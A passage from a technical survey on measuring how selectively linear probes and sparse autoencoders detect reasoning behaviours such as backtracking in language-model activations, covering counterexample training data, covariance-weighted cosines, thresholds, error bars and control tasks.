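Kale and Vishwanath tested this idea on real probes by changing the training data while keeping the classifier the same. The standard negatives came from other moments in attacked conversations. The researchers added clean twins, and also "look-alikes", which are formatted like an attack but contain a harmless notice. The percentages are medians over the six models, at the default threshold and in applications that also appeared in training.

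| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| Standard and twins | 22% | 89% |
| Standard and look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Standard, twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

Adding one kind of negative to the training data mostly fixed the false alarms on that kind. Training the same classifier on the full version of their data instead of the standard data cut false alarms on look-alikes from 95% to 11%. The full version also included plain-text attacks as positives and further moments from clean conversations. All of these probes had an AUROC near 1.00 on the standard test, so that test couldn't have revealed the improvement. False alarms also fell from 81% to 33% on harmless instructions addressed to a human reader, a rival category that no probe had trained on.

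The gain came with weaker detection of plain-text attacks in applications absent from training. At the default threshold, the full version flagged only 58% of these attacks, against 89% for the same classifier trained on standard data. It still ranked them above their clean counterparts reasonably well (AUROC 0.85), so part of the loss came from lower scores overall, and a lower threshold could recover some of it.

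For reasoning traces, the natural equivalent of a clean twin would be a hedge or re-check from the same problem, at a similar point in the trace, after which the model continues its original approach. Collecting such pairs takes more work than using random sentences or, as Venhoff and colleagues did, the full dataset.

The type of probe affects how much a few good counterexamples help. In a difference-of-means probe, a rival category influences the direction only in proportion to its share of the negatives. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their difference-of-means probes were accurate with small training sets but did not improve as the sets grew, whereas logistic regression kept improving. They attribute this to averaging, which limits the influence of individual counterexamples. If a misleading feature appears in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception barely moves the mean,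 but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and controlled how often particular values occurred together in the training data. The performance of logistic-regression probes was stable up to a correlation of 0.5 between two values, and dropped sharply from about 0.9. The researchers point out that, without further assumptions, no method can separate two concepts that always occur together. If nearly every backtracking sentence in a dataset also expresses doubt, collecting ten times as many such sentences won't do much to help a probe distinguish the two, but adding a few dozen that backtrack confidently might.

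Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested what a probe learns besides its target. They trained a probe to detect an object, collected images without the object that the probe wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives. Although its training data contained no images of the object, the second probe detected the object with 74% accuracy on average over 148 objects, compared with 81% for the original probes. The same experiment would be easy to run on a backtracking probe. If a second probe trained this way detected backtracking almost as well as the original, most of the original's accuracy could have come from something other than backtracking.

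### The angle between two directions

Papers often compare behaviours by the cosine similarity of their directions, u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Computing it needs no further labelled data. Venhoff and colleagues cite mostly low values as evidence that the behaviours have separate directions. However, cosine similarity has several problems as a measure of selectivity.

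The cosine between two probes doesn't account for how activations are spread out. For example, two probes in two dimensions with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. But if activations vary independently along the two axes, with a standard deviation of 3 along the first and 1 along the second, the first axis dominates both scores, and the correlation between them is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. A sentence that scores high on one probe will usually score high on the other.

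The remedy is to weight the cosine by the covariance of the activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

With Σ now the covariance over the whole test set, this is the correlation between the scores of probes A and B on that set. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how much the weighting matters. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, or honest answers from lies, in one domain and tested them in another. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in AUROC across domains, and the weighted version explained 98%. In simulations with some other data distributions, the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%. Their explanation is that the activations had 8,192 entries but varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions, so the remaining directions added noise to the cosine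 but barely affected the scores.

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) makes a similar point about word embeddings, where cosine similarity is reliable only if the data spread about equally in every direction (that is, if the covariance matrix is roughly proportional to the identity). *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates. Whitening, which rescales the activations to have equal spread in every direction, is one way to choose them.

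When the vectors are differences between means rather than probe weights, the formula uses the inverse of the covariance, as in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026). This is consistent with the formula above because, for two Gaussian categories with the same covariance Σ and a difference of means δ, the best linear probe has weights Σ⁻¹δ. Substituting these weights into that formula gives the inverse version. The paper estimated each layer's covariance from 600 hidden states, too few to give an invertible matrix for activations with thousands of entries, so it added a small constant to the diagonal.

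Another problem is that zero is not always the right baseline. Suppose each behaviour's direction is its category mean minus the overall mean, as in the work of Venhoff and colleagues, and every sentence belongs to exactly one category. Multiply each direction by its category's frequency and add them up. The first terms add up to the overall mean, and subtracting the overall mean leaves zero. The directions therefore can't all be at right angles to each other. With six equally frequent categories whose directions have the same length L and the same angle between every pair, the squared length of the sum is

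6L² + 30L² × cos = 0

so the cosine is −1/5, or −0.2. Two categories with a measured cosine of 0 would be more similar than this symmetrical arrangement predicts.

Unequal category frequencies can make the baseline cosine positive. If four categories are equally frequent and their means are all the same distance apart, the cosine between any two directions is −0.33. With the same spacing but the frequencies from the first worked example (5%, 10%, 40% and 45%), the cosine between the backtracking and uncertainty directions is +0.18, even though backtracking is no closer to uncertainty than to any other category. Both categories are rare, so the overall mean lies close to the means of the two common ones, and both directions point away from it. A modest positive cosine between two rare behaviours is therefore weak evidence that the model represents them alike. In real label sets the means are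 only roughly equidistant, but computing the baseline for the actual frequencies would still be better than assuming −0.2 for every pair.

The cosine also depends on the training negatives, even when the activations are identical. In the two-dimensional example, the direction from deduction to uncertainty is (2, 0). Its cosine is 0.62 with the 80/20 backtracking probe and 0 with the probe trained against uncertainty alone.

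The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore far from random, but it may still be too small to matter in practice. Sampling noise in either direction pulls the measured cosine towards zero, which makes the directions look more different than they are. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) checks for this by estimating each vector separately from two random halves of the data. The two estimates had a cosine of at least 0.91 for most vectors, but between 0.45 and 0.84 for some. When two estimates of the same vector reach only 0.45, a low cosine with a different vector is weak evidence that the underlying directions differ.

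Finally, cosine is symmetrical, so it can't capture cases where the overlap between two behaviours is not. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, subtracted the average representation of one part of speech from the representations of another in RoBERTa, an older language model. Removing the average for auxiliary verbs reduced a classifier's accuracy on main verbs by 53%, but the reverse reduced accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11%. Cheng and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their steering experiments. Their confidence direction changed the probability of backtracking about as much as a direction fitted to answer commitment did, but the commitment direction had much less effect on the confidence the model reported. In Olmo 3 32B, the difference in reported confidence between positive and negative steering was 4.7 points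 on a 0-to-9 scale for the confidence direction and 1.1 for the commitment direction.

A researcher who has labelled test sentences can compute the pairwise AUROC directly, and doesn't need to infer it from an angle.

### One probe with several classes, or several probes

Training a separate binary probe for each category can give a full table, with a row for each probe and a column for each category. Mueller and colleagues present such a table, testing each probe on all the concept labels. Ideally, accuracy is high on the diagonal and at chance for unrelated concepts. For two values of the same concept, such as past and present tense, accuracy should be below chance, because a good past-tense probe fires when the present tense is absent. The same applies to behaviour labels that exclude each other. With the frequencies of the first worked example, a perfect backtracking probe used to detect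 uncertainty against everything else would have an AUROC of 0.47, below the chance value of 0.50.

The full table can also reveal a response shared by two particular categories, which a single comparison with all the rest may miss. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) searches a model for units that respond to particular personality traits. It selects units that distinguish one trait from all the others, and notes that this method doesn't search for units that respond to two traits together.

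The alternative is one multi-class probe, which gives every category k its own score s_k = w_k·h + b_k and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

P(k) = e^(s_k) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

A multiclass probe is trained to distinguish backtracking from uncertainty, and the difference w_backtracking − w_uncertainty is the direction that separates them. This can work well for a monitor, because a hedge may score high for backtracking without causing a false alarm, as long as it scores higher for uncertainty.

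But the selectivity then comes from comparing the scores, so a researcher who extracts w_backtracking for steering may find that it also responds to doubt. The vector also isn't unique, because adding the same vector to every w_k leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The usual penalty on large weights removes this ambiguity by making the weight vectors sum to zero, which again makes the baseline for cosines negative.

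Multi-class accuracy can mislead when categories differ in size. *Why2Speak* (2026) probes models for decisions about whether to intervene, and uses a five-way probe for the type of intervention. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies in each class. Chance is 0.20, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29, so the probe's result of 0.506 is less impressive than a comparison with chance would suggest. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which categories the probe confuses, so papers should report a table of predicted against actual labels alongside it.

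Some sentences express two behaviours, which distorts the measurement if the test allows only one label per sentence. For example, "I doubt this will work, so I'll count them directly" expresses uncertainty and also changes the approach. If 200 of the 1,000 uncertainty sentences in a test set also backtrack, but are labelled only as uncertainty, a perfect backtracking probe will appear to fire wrongly on 20% of the uncertainty sentences. Its index against uncertainty will be 0.67 instead of 1. Splitting such sentences, as the labelling prompt of Venhoff and colleagues requires, helps when different words express the two behaviours, but often the same words express both.

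Separate binary probes suit this case better because both can fire on the same sentence. To test them, one can sort the sentences into four groups: doubt only, backtracking only, both, and neither. A probe that detects doubt will fire on the doubt-only sentences and not on the backtracking-only ones, and a selective backtracking probe will do the opposite. Sentences with both labels don't show which behaviour a probe detects, so little is lost by leaving them out of the pairwise comparison.

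### Thresholds and error bars

Researchers should choose both the threshold and the layer on validation data, so that the test results don't influence either choice. Cheng and colleagues do the same for steering, choosing the layer and strength on a validation split before using the test set.

A score of zero is a reasonable threshold only if the classes are about as common in use as they were in training. A logistic regression trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, but used where only 5% of sentences backtrack, gives scores that are too high by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, even if nothing else has changed. One can instead choose a threshold that gives a fixed false-alarm rate on ordinary data, which requires no labelled examples of the target. Kale and Vishwanath set one threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and another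 so that it flagged 1% in the application under test. For backtracking, one could set the threshold so that the probe fires on 1% of validation deductions, then measure how often it fires on uncertainty, re-checks and backtracking in the test set.

Error bars require a decision about what counts as one observation. Sentences from the same problem resemble each other, so they aren't independent. If there are m sentences per problem and the correlation between sentences from the same problem is ρ, the variance of an average is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of about

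1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the test set has 1,000 uncertainty sentences, 20 from each of 50 problems, and a probe fires on 30% of them. Treating the sentences as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 33%. With ρ = 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the 1,000 sentences carry about as much information as 208 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 24% to 36%.

The practical solution is to resample problems. This means drawing 50 problems at random with replacement from the 50 in the test set, keeping all the traces and sentences that belong to each, recomputing the firing rates, AUROCs and index, and repeating the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Resampling traces isn't enough if there are several per problem, as in the work of Cheng and colleagues, who sampled four from each model for every problem. Comparing two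 probes requires scoring both on the same resampled problems each time and looking at the difference, because some problems are hard for both.

This procedure treats the probe as fixed, so it doesn't measure the variation from training on a different sample of problems, which requires retraining. With very few problems, such as the ten in Bogdan and colleagues' probe experiment, resampling also gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty, however many sentences the problems contain.

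Taking the highest of several noisy rates as the worst rival's rate tends to overstate it. If a probe truly fires on 10% of each of five rival categories, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest of the five estimates will average about 13.5%. This makes a probe with many rivals look less selective than it is, particularly when the rival categories are small. Researchers can avoid this bias by identifying the worst rival on validation data and estimating its rate on the test set, while still reporting the rates for all the others in case a different one is higher.

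## What do control tasks show, and what do they miss?

A control task tests the probe itself. Researchers replace the real labels with random ones that follow a simple rule, then train the same kind of probe on them. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its score on the real ones is weak evidence about what the model represents. This check is useful, but it doesn't compare the target category with others it could be mistaken for, so a probe can pass and still confuse backtracking with uncertainty.

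### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb, based on the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The training data had 39,832 sentences.

The control task gave each distinct word in the vocabulary one tag, drawn at random with common tags more likely. Every occurrence of the word had that tag, whatever the sentence, so "dog" might be an adverb everywhere. A new probe was trained on the same activations with these labels and tested on held-out sentences.

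ELMo can't have learned these tags, because the researchers made them up after it was trained. The probe has to identify the word behind each activation and memorize that word's tag. This works on held-out sentences because most of their words also occur in the probe's training data. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of test words that appeared in that data, plus whatever guessing achieves on the rest.

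| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it also learns arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones. The linear probe is a better instrument, though it still gets 71% of the arbitrary tags right, so being linear doesn't stop a probe from memorising. Making the probes smaller improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training, is the usual way to restrain a probe, but it didn't help. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from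 4.5 to 4.1.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with tagging because many words nearly always have the same tag. Probes on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings reached 96.3%, so on accuracy alone the second layer would seem to have learned hardly anything about parts of speech, but their selectivity was only 20.6.

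### Should a probe lose marks for learning?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity penalises probes for being good at their job. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activation. A probe's expected log loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the tag. The probe with the lowest expected loss gives the tightest bound. Choosing a weaker probe because it does badly on a control task therefore gives a worse estimate.

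They also point out that a lookup table with no trained weights is the best possible solution to the control task. It returns the tag each word had in training, and the most common tag for new words. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

An alternative to control tasks is to change the input instead of the labels. A "control function" replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, and researchers compare how much information the best probe extracts from the activations and from these vectors. With the language model multilingual BERT, the activations beat ordinary word vectors on part-of-speech tagging in only five of eleven languages.

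However, Pimentel and colleagues' argument also undermines probing in general. A sentence determines BERT's activations, and if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations also determine the sentence. The activations then contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and recommend studying how easy information is to extract, but they don't define ease of extraction.

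A linear probe for backtracking is supposed to show that a weighted sum of activations is enough to detect it, which is a claim about how easily the information can be extracted. The objection is therefore a persuasive argument against using selectivity to choose between a linear probe and a deep one, but it matters less when nearly every probe in the literature is linear.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measure what an activation adds to the word's context-free embedding. They train one probe on the embedding and activation together and another on the embedding alone, then subtract the second probe's score from the first's. This avoids penalising the activation for lacking information the embedding already supplies. When they simply subtracted the embedding's score from the activation's, ELMo's advantage in tagging fell from 0.20 bits at the first layer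 to 0.16 at the second. With the new method it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss came from word identity becoming harder to read. For a backtracking probe, the sentence's position or opening word could replace the embedding.

### A good probe with the worst selectivity

A control task can also rank probes in the opposite order from other tests, as Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found with GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained a prefix of 200 vectors to put before the sentence so that GPT-2 itself would output the part of speech. They compared this with two ordinary probes, which are separate classifiers trained on the activations. They also repeated the tagging task on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, where a probe that only extracts what the model has learned should fail.

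| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| Multilayer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

Always guessing the most common tag gives 12.6% accuracy. On the random model, the prompting probe scored barely above that, while the ordinary probes scored well above it. Prompting is therefore the best probe by this test, although it is the worst by selectivity.

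To find out why, the researchers ran the control task on the random model too. The prompting probe's control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%, and logistic regression's from 48.8% to 35.8%. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's weights, not only on the probe's capacity to memorise. Pre-training evidently makes words easier to identify, which raises control accuracy for any probe that can use this information. Low selectivity can thus reflect the model as well as the probe.

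The random-model test also affects the two kinds of probe differently. A prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, so randomising them disables the probe as well as removing the information it is meant to extract, whereas a separate classifier still receives some trace of the word. The researchers suggest a similar explanation and say the question needs further study. It seems safer to conclude that the two tests measure different things than that prompting is more selective.

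### Sentences do not repeat

Control tasks for words work because words recur, whereas sentences in reasoning traces mostly don't recur exactly. If each sentence gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises from the training sentences helps with the test sentences, so control accuracy falls to chance.

A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries can usually fit any labelling of 4,000 training sentences without error, including the random labels of a control task. On held-out control sentences, it will still be right only about half the time if the two labels are equally common. Selectivity is then just the probe's accuracy on the real task minus chance.

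Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes on representations of country names to predict whether two countries share a border, and used randomly permuted labels as the control. Accuracy with the real labels ranged from 81% to 87% across six models, and control accuracy from 49% to 52%. Here, subtracting control accuracy added noise but no information. Word2Vec, an older word-vector model, had higher selectivity than BERT (0.36 against 0.34) despite lower accuracy (84.9% against 85.6%), only because its control accuracy happened to be 49% instead of 51%.

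Recent work on reasoning gives similar results. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) trains probes to predict which reasoning steps matter for the answer. Its probes score 50% on fully random labels, which the paper describes as expected.

Shuffled labels can still reveal mistakes in the procedure. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the training labels but not the test labels, to check that performance doesn't come from the balance of labels or the fitting procedure alone. The check is more useful if it repeats every choice the researcher made. If someone reports the best of 48 layers on the test set, the best of 48 shuffled-label probes will also beat chance, and the amount above chance is an estimate of how much choosing the layer this way inflates the result.

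### Controls for reasoning traces

Hewitt and Liang assigned random labels by word rather than by example so that the control labels would follow the same pattern in held-out data. A control task for reasoning traces likewise needs a feature that recurs across traces, such as the opening word of a sentence. Each opening word could get a random label, so that, for example, all sentences beginning with "Wait" are positive and all those beginning with "So" are negative. A high score would show that a probe can recognise and use opening words, but not that the probe trained on real backtracking labels does so.

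Researchers can check more directly whether a probe relies on opening words by shuffling the real backtracking labels among sentences with the same opening word. Each opening word keeps its true rate of backtracking, but the labels are otherwise random. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences backtrack, and "Wait" opens 60 of these and 40 of the other 900. A probe that only recognises "Wait" gets an AUROC of (1 + 0.60 − 0.04)/2, or about 0.78, on both the shuffled and the real labels. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on the real labels would beat this control by only 0.12, though it beats chance by 0.40.

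A control task can instead give each problem a random label. If sentences from one problem appear in both the training and test data, the probe can identify the problem and apply the label it memorised, so a high control score shows how much a careless split could inflate the real result. If the split keeps each problem whole, the test problems are all new and the control score falls to chance. That is reassuring about the split, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity to memorise.

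The same positions recur across traces. *Refit the Probe* (2026) controls for position by moving whole sequences of labels from one input to another, so that each position keeps its usual mix of labels. On three synthetic tasks, control accuracy stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of what position alone would give, while the real probes scored between 94% and 100%. In reasoning traces, this method would also preserve patterns in the order of labels, such as a tendency for backtracking to follow doubt, but it would be harder to apply because traces differ in length.

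The most detailed adaptation to reasoning comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. For each question, the model first reasons step by step. The researchers then insert the activation from each token of this reasoning into a second run, in which the model must answer immediately. They label the activation "recovering" if the second run now gives the right answer and "failed" otherwise. The probe predicts this label rather than a behaviour category. They trained one probe for each of 25 tasks on each of two models, and kept all the activations from one question on the same side of the split.

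Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating position. The researchers used two controls:

- The origin control gives every activation at a position the same random label, so the probe can solve it only by identifying positions.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so the probe can solve it only by predicting each position's success rate.

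| Mean over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes. Origin selectivity was negative only for Qwen's causal judgement probe, which scored barely above chance on the real labels (0.524).

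The within-position score is more relevant for ruling out position as an explanation. In the origin control, neighbouring positions can have opposite labels, which a linear probe may fail to learn even if it can easily tell early positions from late ones. The real success rates presumably change more smoothly with position. A probe that uses position to predict them could therefore still score low on the origin control. The score of 0.55 on the within-position control suggests that position alone predicts little.

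The within-position control doesn't rule out differences between questions. Each question has only one reasoning trace, so two activations at the same position always come from different questions. If some questions have many recovering activations and others few, a probe could beat the control by detecting easier questions. A backtracking probe could do the same by detecting harder questions, if models backtrack more on those. Shuffling labels within each trace would test this, because it keeps the amount of backtracking per question but randomises where it happens.

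The position controls would also need some adjusting for behaviour categories. Mehrafarin and Konstas had a label for every token and hundreds of questions per task, so most positions had many examples. Backtracking labels apply to whole sentences and are much rarer, so researchers would probably have to group positions, for example into tenths of the trace. Within a wide group, the probe could still benefit from distinguishing earlier sentences from later ones.

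### Training in one condition and testing in another

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a control that changes the test data but not the labels. An open reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, played 50 games with low reasoning effort and 50 with high. In each game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the model tries buttons for several rounds before naming the biased one.

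The probes used the average activation over the last five tokens of the reasoning trace to predict which button the model chose in each round, which again is not a behaviour category. Within each effort condition, low or high, they reached an R² above 0.8, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Probes trained on one condition and tested on the other had an R² near zero or negative at every layer. The researchers conclude that the model represents its choices differently in the two conditions, and that the probes don't just read something common to both, such as a button's letter in the trace.

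R² is a strict measure for this purpose. If higher effort shifted all activations by a constant amount, the probe's predictions would be off by a constant and R² could fall sharply, even if the same direction still separated the choices. Reporting AUROC as well would help distinguish such a shift from a case where the direction no longer separates the choices, because adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change their ranking.

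How to interpret the result depends on what the probe is for. Guiomar and colleagues regard the failure to transfer as evidence that they found something specific to each condition. The same failure would count against a backtracking probe, which should work at any level of effort. Successful transfer would be necessary but not sufficient to show that a probe detects backtracking, because a probe that detects doubt might transfer just as well.

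### A probe that passes every control

A set of 1,000 held-out sentences might contain 100 that backtrack, 100 that express uncertainty and 800 that do neither. A probe that detects backtracking perfectly would have an AUROC of 1.00 for backtracking against everything else. A probe that responds to any hedge or reversal, and gives all 200 of these sentences the same high score, would have an AUROC of 0.94.

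Suppose also that "Wait" opens 40 of the backtracking sentences, 40 of the uncertain ones and 20 of the rest. Suppose too that 75 of the backtracking sentences and 425 of the non-backtracking sentences come from the second half of their traces. The table gives the best AUROC a control probe could achieve by guessing, by using the opening word or by using position, and the resulting selectivity of the two real probes.

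| Backtracking labels shuffled among | Control AUROC | Selectivity, perfect probe | Selectivity, hedge-or-reversal probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Sentences that open alike ("Wait" or not) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Sentences in the same half of the trace | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The hedge-or-reversal probe comfortably passes all three controls. It scores about 0.06 below the perfect probe in every row because each control subtracts the same number from both scores. Random labels for each opening word or position would not widen this gap, since they would also subtract the same number from both. If hedges and reversals each look the same at low and high effort, the probe will also transfer between effort levels. Yet its AUROC is 0.50 when it only has to distinguish backtracking from uncertainty, compared with 1.00 for the perfect probe.

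A control task would probably have missed a similar problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, where probes distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy. With shuffled labels, accuracy would have been about 33%, giving a high selectivity of 67 points. But accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed from the activations whatever could be predicted from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

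A control task can reveal that a probe confuses its target with a rival category only if the task includes that category. In the example, one could shuffle the backtracking labels among the 200 sentences that backtrack or express uncertainty and leave the other 800 as negatives. A control probe that learns to detect any hedge or reversal would then score 0.94, so the hedge-or-reversal probe would have a selectivity of zero and the perfect probe only 0.06. Leaving the other 800 sentences out of the test lowers the control probe's score to 0.50. Each probe's selectivity is then its pairwise AUROC minus chance, which is 0 for the hedge-or-reversal probe and 0.50 for the perfect probe. Unlike the other controls, this one requires labels for uncertainty as well as backtracking.

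## How selective are the probes that have been reported?

No published study appears to report how often a separate backtracking probe fires on each of the other behaviour categories. Cheng and colleagues have the nearest cross-table, but it measures the effects of steering, not detection. The best evidence on detection is in an appendix to *Thought Anchors*, which describes a probe that sorts sentences into eight categories. This probe rarely misclassifies a re-check as an expression of uncertainty, but it has no separate class for backtracking.

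### A probe for eight categories

Bogdan and colleagues trained one multi-class logistic regression on each sentence's average activation at the last layer (layer 47, counting from 0) of the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. They standardised each entry of the activation, trained the probe on four fifths of the responses and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth. The 20 responses average 144 sentences, so the dataset contained at most about 2,900 sentences.

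Calculations make up 33% of the sentences and final answers only 0.7%. The researchers weighted each category inversely to its frequency, so a final-answer sentence counts about 47 times as much in training as a calculation. This makes the probe less likely to miss sentences in rare categories, but more likely to put ordinary sentences into those categories by mistake.

The probe's macro-F1 is 0.71. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores, each calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the share of the category's sentences that the probe finds. The probe correctly classified 74% of active computation sentences, 79% of uncertainty management sentences and 83% of problem setup sentences. For fact retrieval, plan generation, result consolidation and self checking, it correctly classified between about 60% and 68%. It also correctly classified 85% of final-answer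 sentences, but there were probably only about 20 of them.

The confusion matrix also shows how often the probe wrongly classified each other category as uncertainty management:

| True category | Share of sentences | Classified as uncertainty management |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty management | 14.0% | 79% |
| Self checking | – | 9% |
| Plan generation | 15.5% | 8% |
| Fact retrieval | 20.1% | 5% |
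| Result consolidation | – | 3% |
| Problem setup | 2.4% | 2% |
| Active computation | 32.7% | 1% |
| Final answer emission | 0.7% | 0% |

Self checking is the worst rival, with an index of (0.79 − 0.09)/(0.79 + 0.09), or about 0.80. The index is 0.90 against the unweighted average of all seven rivals. In the other direction, the probe classified 7–8% of uncertainty sentences as self checking. These are good results for two categories that are hard to tell apart. Some of the confusion may come from GPT-4o, which sometimes labelled an announced re-check as uncertainty.

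Self checking and result consolidation make up most of the remaining 15% of sentences. Depending on how that 15% divides between them, 74% to 78% of the sentences that the probe classifies as uncertainty management really have that label. Plan generation is more common than self checking, so it probably accounts for more of the false alarms.

### What the 79% leaves open

Uncertainty management includes both doubt and backtracking, so the 79% doesn't show how well the probe detects either. If a fifth of these sentences are backtracking, the probe could miss all of them and still reach 79% by finding nearly all the others. It could also detect backtracking perfectly and miss some of the doubt. The researchers could check this without retraining the probe by relabelling the 400 or so uncertainty sentences as doubt or backtracking and counting how many of each it detects. To find out whether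 the activations separate the two, they would have to retrain the probe with a class for each.

The low rate on self-checking also depends partly on the probe's format, because its eight scores compete with each other. A separate uncertainty probe with a fixed threshold might fire on many more re-checks, so the published table doesn't show how often eight separate probes would fire.

Bogdan and colleagues also didn't report a text baseline. This matters particularly for their design because the average includes any opening "Wait", and the last layer's output goes almost directly into the prediction of the next word, so a classifier that saw only the words might do nearly as well. High accuracy alone wouldn't rule out such a shortcut, as *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* shows with probes that picked up format. The appendix gives results for only one layer, so it doesn't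 show whether the categories are easier or harder to separate in the middle of the model, where researchers usually steer.

The number of problems limits the precision of all these figures. If sentences from the same problem had a correlation of 0.2, ten problems with about 40 uncertainty sentences each would provide about as much information as 46 independent sentences. The 95% interval around 79% would then run from roughly 67% to 91%, so the probe's ranking of the categories could easily change with ten different problems.

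### Directions found without labels

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to look for behaviours in activations. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_decᵀ z + b_dec

Each entry of z, called a feature, is the amount of one direction in the activation h, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ plus a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in z. Training requires no behaviour labels, so in principle the directions could reveal categories that nobody thought to define.

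*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* applies this method to a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. The researchers split its answers to 500 mathematics problems into steps at line breaks, took the activation at each break, and trained an autoencoder with 2,048 directions. To interpret the directions, they recorded which were most active for each of GPT-5's three labels (reflection, backtracking and other), measuring each direction's activity by its largest value.

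A feature's largest value on backtracking steps doesn't show how active it is on other steps. A feature that peaked on one dramatic change of approach could rank among the top backtracking features even if it was also active in a third of all reflections. The researchers evidently knew about such overlaps, because they filtered out directions with strong activity for several behaviours before steering. This precaution is sensible, but it selects the cleanest directions. The paper doesn't report how many directions they discarded, which would help indicate how much backtracking and reflection overlap.

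To measure how well the groups of directions separate, the researchers used silhouette scores. For a direction whose average distance is a to the others in its group and b to those in the nearest other group, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

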